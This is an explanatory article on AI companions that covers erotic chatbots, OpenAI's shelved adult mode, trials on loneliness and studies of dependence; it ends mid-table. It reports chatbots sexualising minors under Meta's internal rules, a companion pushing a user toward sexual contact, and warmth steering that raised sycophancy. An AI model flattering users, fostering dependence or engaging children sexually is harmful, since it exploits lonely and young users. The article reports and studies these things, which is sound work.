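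Small, little-known specialist companies supply most of the market for sexually explicit chatbots. Some users instead run open models on their own computers, where no operator can restrict the content. Replika's operator sold erotic role-play until 2023, when it removed the feature. Character.AI allowed romance but banned pornographic content even for adults, and many of its users complained about the filter for years.

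xAI is the large company that has gone furthest. When it launched its anime companion Ani, reporters found that enough flirting would raise an affection score and get her to appear in lingerie. Apple's App Store rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds. TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Grok's "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions. Several people in *Large Language Lovers* praised Grok for that looseness while disliking its "frat-boy" manner. The same permissiveness has had victims who never agreed to anything: people used Grok to fabricate sexual images of real people, including children, as *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, recalls.

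In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its testers, using accounts registered to teenagers, had drawn Meta's chatbots, some with celebrity voices, into sexual role-play. Meta called the tests manufactured. That August, Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbot behaviour, which deemed it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe sexual acts to a child. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were inconsistent with its policies, and removed them. The Reuters report is more damaging because testers can push a chatbot into almost anything, whereas Meta's own staff had written and approved the rules.

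### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI put its planned adult mode for ChatGPT on hold indefinitely in March 2026. *Large Language Lovers* calls the plan abandoned as of that month, but OpenAI has not cancelled it. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article from September, still described the mode as postponed and reported that ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit requests. OpenAI has not released the mode or set a date for it.

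*Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's written rules for its models began allowing some erotica in February 2025. That August, chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar", which would "juice growth". 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* cited this remark in October, when Altman announced that verified adults would soon get erotica. He defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world".

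OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December 2025 to early 2026. In January, it briefed its council of eight outside advisers on wellbeing, who unanimously objected. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". In March, OpenAI postponed the launch again because it said other work was "a higher priority for more users", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month, it shelved the plan and told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

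The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and that reversing this was harder than its engineers expected. Training data with sexual material led the models to produce scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation.

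The age check estimated a user's age from behaviour. The Next Web reports that it was wrong for about 10% of users. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a more useful figure from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, 120,000 of every million teenagers on ChatGPT would have had access to the adult mode. The planned mode was limited to text, which would have reduced the harm but not the number of teenagers with access.

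In August 2026, however, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that has tighter limits on sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). This shows that OpenAI can switch off declarations of affection. Elgan considers the change an admission that OpenAI knows the adult product is harmful, but that doesn't follow, since plenty of things are reasonable for adults and not for 14-year-olds.

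### Harmless choice or exploitation?

One argument for letting adults sext with chatbots is that they already do. The forum post *OpenAI's NSFW policy* points out that people have been sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring the warnings. These chats are private and involve no other person, and adults can buy erotic novels without having to prove anything about their relationships. Refusing can also do harm if it pushes people towards companies with weaker safeguards, as it did when some interviewees moved to Grok. How often that happens is unknown, because the 13 interviewees were unusually committed and don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole.

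Critics worry more about companies selling affection to people who have too little of it than about the explicit words. Qian told Fortune (2025) that she feared for real relationships once chatbots that already flatter people offer explicit content around the clock. Some of the Reddit posts should bother defenders of free choice. One member applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to "my baby". Another noticed that the model had begun pushing for sexual contact. Others feared that the price would rise until they couldn't afford their partner, or that advertisements would appear in his replies. Adults can consent to erotica, but consenting to a relationship is harder when a company can change the terms after they have fallen in love.

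On the evidence so far, concerns about exploitation apply more to pricing and design than to erotica. People became attached to ChatGPT while it was refusing explicit requests, and few of them said sex was what they wanted, so a ban on erotica would not prevent most of the attachment. Erotica might still deepen it, as OpenAI's advisers feared, but neither the Reddit study nor the interviews tested that. Neither had a control group, so they also can't show whether lonely people end up worse off.

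## Do AI companions make people less lonely?

A chat with an AI companion usually leaves people slightly less lonely than they were 15 minutes earlier, but the relief doesn't seem to build up. In trials lasting two or three weeks, researchers did not find that chatting with a companion every day left people less lonely than writing in a journal or playing word games. The effect on contact with other people is the least certain, because the studies that suggest a decline either covered AI use in general or couldn't separate cause from effect.

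### Relief straight after a chat

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiments on short-term relief from loneliness. In one, paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after a 15-minute activity. They either chatted with an AI companion called Jessie, chatted with Jessie presented as a human, chatted with a human stranger, watched YouTube or did nothing. Among those who knew Jessie was a chatbot, average loneliness fell from 33.51 to 26.75, a drop of 6.8 points or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

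How good this looks depends on the comparison:

| What the comparison group did | Change in its loneliness | Extra relief from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9 points up | 11.7 points |
| Watched YouTube | 3.1 points down | 3.7 points |
| Chatted with a stranger | 7.1 points down | About zero |

The chatbot's advantage over doing nothing seems three times as large as its advantage over YouTube, partly because people told to sit alone with their thoughts got lonelier. The claim that it beats YouTube at all is shaky. The drop in loneliness was statistically significant in the chatbot group, meaning larger than chance would usually produce, and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group, but that doesn't show that the two drops differ. The chatbot group had only 54 people and the YouTube group 37. De Freitas and colleagues had also excluded about half of their 601 recruits,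 mostly for wrongly answering a question about what the survey had asked them, though the results held when these people were included.

A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, suggests that the companion's manner matters a lot. It compared three chatbots that ran on the same model, GPT-4, with different instructions. Fifteen minutes with the companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. An assistant told to stay formal and unemotional reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could only handle sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference. Participants also rated how far they felt heard, on average giving the companion 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. However, the assistant was much colder than ordinary ChatGPT, so the gap between a companion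 app and a typical assistant is probably smaller than in this experiment.

People who rate their loneliness before and after a friendly chat can guess what the researchers hope to see, and may answer accordingly. De Freitas and colleagues ran a further experiment that measured loneliness only afterwards, and people who had talked to the companion still reported less of it than the comparison groups. They also asked a separate group to imagine a week of daily chats. That group predicted an average drop in loneliness of 4.4 points per chat, while people who had the chats reported a drop of 5.9. Expectation could therefore account for much of the relief, but probably not all of it.

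### Change over weeks

A week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues is the best test of whether relief from loneliness lasts until the next day. They gave the chatbot Jessie a memory and had 314 people talk to it for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. Loneliness fell after every session, most on the first day and by similar, smaller amounts after that. Averaged over the week, it was 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after.

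The scores before each chat are better evidence of lasting change. If the relief had carried over, the chatbot users would have started each session less lonely than the control group. Apparently they didn't, since the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five, much like the chatbot users' 36.6 before chatting. Loneliness fell gradually during the week in both groups, perhaps because being asked daily how they felt was a little comforting. De Freitas (2026), in a review of the field titled *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accepts that the benefits didn't accumulate and describes them as acute rather than durable.

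*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) tested a longer period with 296 students in their first semester of university, when many people are lonely. Each day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person were less lonely on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after an interaction with a chatbot.

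Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, though, and Li suspects Sam helped less because students lacked the chance to give support as well as receive it. De Freitas objects in his review that the students paired with each other had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. The first is a fair objection to the comparison with people, because a student who has met her texting partner has also gained a possible friend on campus. But it doesn't explain why two weeks of chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than two weeks of writing one sentence a day.

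Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial AI companion, or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. They checked compliance with time-stamped screenshots. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships.

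That result is less conclusive than it sounds. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the smallest difference that the trial had a good chance of detecting, in standard deviations, was about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{78} + \frac{1}{77}} \approx 0.45$$

where 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of spotting a real effect. The relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured after a single chat was about half that size. So the trial makes a large benefit or harm over three weeks unlikely, but could easily have missed a small one.

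Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether the chatbot was habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group (22%) had continued using it at all, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) from the group given the word game Wordle. These participants were paid to try Replika, and people who seek out a companion may find it much harder to stop.

The largest of these trials is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. It had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, which produced over 300,000 messages. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. It randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal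 matters or anything they liked. Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use of the chatbot. Making a chatbot sound warmer may matter less than many people fear, at least over a month.

Fang and colleagues did find that people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on these outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially drawn to it, were more emotionally dependent on it and had more problematic use. The experiment randomised the kind of chat but let each person decide how much to use it, so these findings don't establish that heavy use causes harm. Someone having a miserable month might well talk to ChatGPT for longer. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

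A UK trial of companion-style chatbots also found no benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks. The main exception is a six-week trial of a wellness companion for college students, published in 2026, which De Freitas co-wrote and describes in his review. Students with the app became less lonely, felt more connected to their university and had better overall well-being than students without it. However, the control group received nothing, and an app designed for wellness may work differently from a chatbot that acts as an open-ended friend or partner.

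### Contact with other people

In the newest experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and installed software that blocked more than thirty such assistants. About half the users had to abstain for 14 days. The rest abstained for one day, so that both groups would feel they were in the same sort of study.

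Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the control group, a very small effect. People also had more in-person interactions (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. The average increase in time spent socialising was not significant, though the gap between the groups widened as the days passed. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people were still answering. Emotional state and general well-being didn't improve.

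Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The effect seems to come from resuming small exchanges that AI had replaced, such as asking a colleague how to do something. In their written answers, 7.7% of the abstainers mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. If removing a work tool has this effect, removing a companion might have a larger one, since a companion competes more directly with friends. But it might have the opposite effect on someone with few friends.

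*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the longest study of companions themselves. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, those who used chatbots more intensively, used them more for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with people in person. Those who spent less time with people also had lower well-being, and this difference in time accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and well-being.

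This fits the theory that companions displace friends, but it fits other explanations nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone whose best friend moves away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more. Initial chatbot use had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, and the indirect link, through continued use, was only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out.

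Trials that assigned people to use a chatbot have found little sign that it displaces human contact. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users reported a stronger wish to connect than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not after three. They also describe a five-week trial by other researchers in which people who used chatbots for social and emotional conversation grew fonder of spending time with others. Ten minutes a day with a chatbot leaves plenty of time for friends, but an hour every evening might not, and none of these trials assigned anyone that much use.

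### Which comes first, loneliness or the companion?

People who use AI companions are often lonelier than other people. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. This gap could appear even if the app had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to use it.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are lonely and score 50 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Suppose 40% of the lonely people and 10% of the others take up a companion, which makes 80 users from each group, and that the companion changes nobody's loneliness. The average scores are then

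$$\text{users: } \frac{80 \times 50 + 80 \times 30}{160} = 40 \qquad \text{non-users: } \frac{120 \times 50 + 720 \times 30}{840} \approx 32.9$$

A survey would find that users were seven points lonelier than non-users on average, and that half of users were lonely, compared with 14% of non-users. The whole difference comes from who signed up. This difference could even hide a benefit. If the companion lowered every user's loneliness score by three points, users would average 37 and still be lonelier than non-users.

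Studies that follow the same people over time can test whether changes in chatbot use come before or after changes in loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. (Dunn was also the senior author of the texting trial.) The results differed between their two measures. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased went on to become lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

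In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is unsurprising that loneliness leads people to chatbots. She finds the reverse effect, that of chatbot use on loneliness, more surprising and important. The evidence for it is weaker, however, because it appeared on only one of two measures. The analyses were also exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns without fixing a single test in advance, and they urge caution about firm conclusions.

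Repeated surveys also can't rule out events that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. Someone going through a divorce might start talking to a chatbot within days and then grow lonelier for months, even if the chatbot made no difference. Folk told 404 Media that he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral" for this reason, though he thinks it suggests a feedback loop. He compared chatbots to junk food because people enjoy them at the time, but they may not nourish people as human relationships do. The comparison is consistent with companions giving quick relief without lasting change, but studies haven't proven that they also do harm over time, as a bad diet does.

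### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between studies comes from their control groups. Companions appeared to help in studies where the other group did nothing or filled in a questionnaire, as in the six-week student trial and the week with Jessie. Where the other group had a small daily task, such as a journal entry or a crossword, the benefit disappeared. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having something pleasant to do each day. But that can't explain all of it, because in the three-chatbot experiment the companion gave more immediate relief than the assistant, even though both groups chatted for 15 minutes. The comparison with other activities is more useful for a lonely person deciding how to spend the evening, unless they have already tried the alternatives, in which case the comparison with doing nothing matters more.

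The participants also differ from people who seek out companions. Most of the trials recruited paid volunteers or students, who weren't looking for an AI friend and in many cases weren't especially lonely. In the experiments with Jessie, average loneliness before a chat was mostly between 30 and 45 out of 100. Someone who has chosen a companion, named it and spent months shaping its character might benefit or be harmed far more. Trials of assigned use are evidence about what would happen if a university or health service gave companions to everybody, but they are a poor guide to the effects on people who were already determined to have one.

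For people who already have AI companions, an assigned chatbot may be a reasonable substitute for one they chose. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 companion users to chat with a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, they had begun to see it much as they saw their own companion. The experiment examined perceptions and attachment, not loneliness, but it suggests that researchers could run more realistic trials by recruiting existing users.

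The trials described here were also much shorter, lasting between 15 minutes and six weeks, whereas the relationships in *Large Language Lovers* had lasted about ten months on average. Novelty could make a companion seem better in its first week than it will later, but a bond that takes months to form would barely have begun when most of these trials ended.

### Who seems to benefit, and who doesn't

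The evidence for using a companion is strongest for people who feel lonely at a particular moment and have nobody suitable to talk to. New students with plenty of possible friends nearby seem to gain little beyond a better mood, and would probably do better to text a classmate. In UBC Psychology's account of the trial, Dunn suggests that companions could be more valuable for isolated people, such as the elderly.

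AI companions could plausibly make people less lonely, but the trials so far can't confirm it. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) found only three randomised trials on loneliness, with 190 people in total. Their combined results gave an estimated reduction of 0.67 standard deviations, which would be substantial, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from an enormous benefit to serious harm. The trials' results also differed sharply, and the review covered robots as well as chatbots. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found more studies by including any with measurements before and after, but nine of their 17 used physical robots.

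*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely two months later. Participants chose how often to use it, so the healthier or more cheerful among them may have used it most.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. The headline goes further than this finding, because people with few friends and a pressing need for support may have been unhappy before they started using the app. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that the more vulnerable people in their Replika group, judged by mental health, loneliness and self-esteem, reported larger effects on their social lives, but there were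 only 31 of them.

Users' own accounts are often more positive than their questionnaire scores. In the same trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on a separate 18-question scale of social health. They may have noticed an improvement that the scale missed, or they may have credited Replika because they liked it. In the student survey that De Freitas cites, 30 of the 1,006 Replika users volunteered that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have recovered anyway, but even a few cases in which Replika helped would matter a great deal.

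None of these studies measures the effects of having an AI partner for years. The trials assigned friendly conversation, and romance was rare even among Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users. Of the 331 who were still using chatbots after a year, 3.6% (about 12 people) described a romantic or intimate partner. A man who stops dating because his AI companion is enough might be less lonely on most evenings for three years but also miss the chance to meet someone. A loneliness scale given after four weeks could detect the drop in loneliness but not the missed chance.

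## Do users become dependent on their companions?

Most chatbot users don't seem to become dependent, but a minority report trouble stopping. Warmer chatbots make attachment more likely. The best evidence comes from a month-long British trial that randomly assigned people versions of a chatbot that differed in warmth. People who got a warmer version were sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion later, but their emotional and social health was no better. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many users are dependent, partly because researchers don't agree on how to define dependence.

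### Heavy use, attachment, dependence and addiction

Suppose Dev, the hypothetical user from earlier, talks to his companion Juno for three hours a night. That is heavy use, but it may not harm him. If he also looks forward to the chats and would be sad to lose them, he is attached. If he has tried to cut back and failed, even though he now finds the chats dull, he is dependent. Addiction is a stronger claim because it normally means the habit has damaged his work, health or relationships and he carries on anyway.

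*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that many used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining any of them. Nearly all the studies relied on questionnaires, most surveyed people only once, and 20 sampled university or college students. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that chatbot addiction has no agreed definition, and that critics see too little evidence of real impairment.

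The questionnaires mostly borrow their warning signs from research on drugs, gaming and smartphones, such as constant thoughts about the activity, distress when it is unavailable, a need for more of it to get the same satisfaction, and failed attempts to stop. Some of these signs fit relationships badly, because a person who has just fallen in love also thinks about someone all day and is miserable when they leave. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares this reaction to withdrawal but accepts that it may not amount to a clinical condition. The reaction also resembles the way people respond to a break-up. Losing control of one's use, or neglecting other parts of life because of it, is better evidence of dependence than sadness is.

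### Liking and wanting

People usually want what they like, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he knows he will hardly enjoy. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food but still showed normal signs of pleasure when the researchers put a sweet liquid in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without enjoying it more. In a human experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a button that delivered a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that it gave them only salt water.

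Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive in vulnerable people, so their cravings grow even if their pleasure fades. Many people who take an addictive drug never reach that point. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. So even if AI companions can be addictive, most users might never become addicted.

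The warning sign of dependence on a companion would be that a user enjoys the chats less each week but finds them harder to give up. An operator couldn't distinguish that user from a satisfied customer by looking at retention figures.

### Changing a chatbot's warmth from the inside

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They needed chatbots that differed in how strongly they invited a bond but were otherwise as similar as possible. They studied relationship-seeking behaviour, which includes joking, voicing emotions, claiming to have had personal experiences and showing a personal interest in the user.

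A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model picks its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's numbers at one of these layers:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's own list, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is its strength. A positive $\lambda$ makes the replies more relationship-seeking, a negative one makes them more distant, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

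To find the vector $v$, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant reply to the same conversation. They trained $v$ so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. They trained 32 such vectors and chose one for the 31st layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, because it changed the model's manner a lot without making the model less coherent.

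The trials used five steering strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as the strength rose. Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer or colder, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

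Steering changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials didn't use strengths this extreme, but their warmer versions probably flattered people more too, so the trials can't separate the effect of friendliness from the effect of flattery.

### A month of conversations

The main trial, in spring 2025, recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and race. They each chatted with one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who started, 91% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier sessions or didn't.

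The table compares people who used the two warm versions (0.5 and 1) with people who used the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1) in the month-long trial. Every measure runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by the chatbot and connected to it | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
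| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Saw the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session only 4 points more. About half of this change came from people growing to like the cold versions more, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. A company that trains its chatbot on people's reactions to single conversations would therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy a warm one after a month.

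Sadness about the conversations ending, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by almost 2 points a week on average over the month, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access and a paid activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the paid activity may explain part of the rise, but it can't explain the 6-point gap between warm and cold versions, because the payments ended for everyone. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions.

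Questionnaires about sadness may not reflect what people do, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies. On average, participants weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

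Moderate warmth, at a strength of 0.5, produced the most engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship. People liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it, so an operator that tones down an effusive companion could make users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the trial's scale, between the unmodified Llama and the version that people became most attached to.

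Memory had little effect on attachment, even though people noticed whether the chatbot had it. People who discussed emotional matters relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who debated policy, about three times the effect of warmth. But Fang and colleagues found that neither the topic nor a more engaging voice significantly affected emotional dependence. The results may differ because the trials measured different things and because the steering vector changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded.

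After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health between people with warm versions and people with cold ones was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect was tiny. The difference in social health was 0.04, which was also not significant. People felt a little better straight after chatting with a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had chatted only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that they missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

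### What the 23% figure means

Kirk and colleagues also looked for individuals whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. For each person, they estimated whether ratings of the chatbot and sadness about stopping at the end of the week were rising or falling. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more but became less sad to stop. The remaining 23.0% liked it less but became sadder to stop, a profile the researchers call "decoupled dependency".

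The profile depends on the direction of each trend, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a large one. If ratings had drifted at random, with rises and falls equally common and unrelated, about 25% of people would have fitted the profile. Nobody interviewed or diagnosed the people who did fit it. For these reasons, the result doesn't mean that 23% of users were becoming dependent.

Sadness is also a debatable measure of wanting. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, wanting is an urge to seek something out, which is different from distress at losing it. Interest in future AI companionship is closer to this urge, and the warm versions did increase that interest.

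The comparison between warm and cold versions is more useful than the 23%, because random drift should affect both groups equally. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", which is how many people must have the warm version for one extra person to fit the dependency profile:

$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{share with warm versions} - \text{share with cold versions}}$$

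The warm versions led to about one more case for every 23 people, or 4.3 per 100. The increase was about one for every 11 people, or 9 per 100, when the researchers compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version to people who debated policy with a cold one. That comparison is closer to real companionship.

The paper also gives the first result as an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If about 21% of people with cold versions fitted the profile, which is consistent with 23% overall, the calculation for the warm versions is

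$$\frac{0.21}{0.79} \approx 0.266, \qquad 0.266 \times 1.28 \approx 0.340, \qquad \frac{0.340}{1 + 0.340} \approx 0.254$$

The share rises from 21% to about 25.4%. This is an increase of 4.4 percentage points, and 1/0.044 is about 23.

The figure of 23 is imprecise. Kirk and colleagues got a p-value of 0.025 using a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Calculated from that p-value, the plausible range runs from almost no extra cases to nearly 9 per 100. The result for warm, emotional conversations is firmer, with a p-value of 0.002.

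### How far the trial applies to real companions

As in most of the loneliness trials, the participants hadn't sought out a companion. They earned £12 an hour for short chats with an assigned companion, so they may have become less attached than people who choose their own. Llama-3.1-70B was also far smaller than the leading models of 2025, and a more capable model might hold people's interest longer.

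Because participants were paid, the trial also can't show whether anyone would have struggled to stop. In Guingrich and Graziano's smaller trial, more people kept playing word games than kept using Replika after the payments ended. De Freitas cites this as a reason not to treat companions as inherently addictive.

Surveys that follow people for longer also suggest that serious problems are uncommon. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 American adults a year after they had taken part in an experiment. Those who had chatted with an AI system every day for five weeks about social and emotional matters showed no more problematic use than the others. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people scored above the midpoint and nobody reached 4.

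Those low scores may understate dependence. Suh and colleagues left out two questions from the original scale, about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey asked similar ones. Such anxiety and failed attempts are two of the clearest signs of dependence. The people who didn't return for the follow-up were also younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had a mental health condition.

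People's reasons for using AI were more closely related to problematic use than how often they used it. Those who had given any social or escapist motive in 2024 scored about half a point higher on the problematic use scale a year later. Problematic use correlated at 0.69 with using AI to manage feelings or difficulties and at 0.44 with frequency of use. However, part of the stronger correlation may come from overlap between the questions. The scale counts turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher even if they are in full control of their use.

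Zhang and colleagues surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of them had stopped using it by the second survey. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to continue, but those who had used it mainly for companionship were not. Continued use doesn't by itself show dependence, since people also keep using things they enjoy.

### Teenagers who rely on companions too much

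Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings about adults may not apply to teenagers, but gives teenagers' stage of development as a reason to expect that humanlike chatbots could harm them. Much of what researchers know about teenagers' dependence comes from what teenagers write online.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from Character.AI's Reddit forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17, and looked for six components of behavioural addiction. The table shows one example of each component, with the share of posts that mentioned it.

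| Component | Example | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
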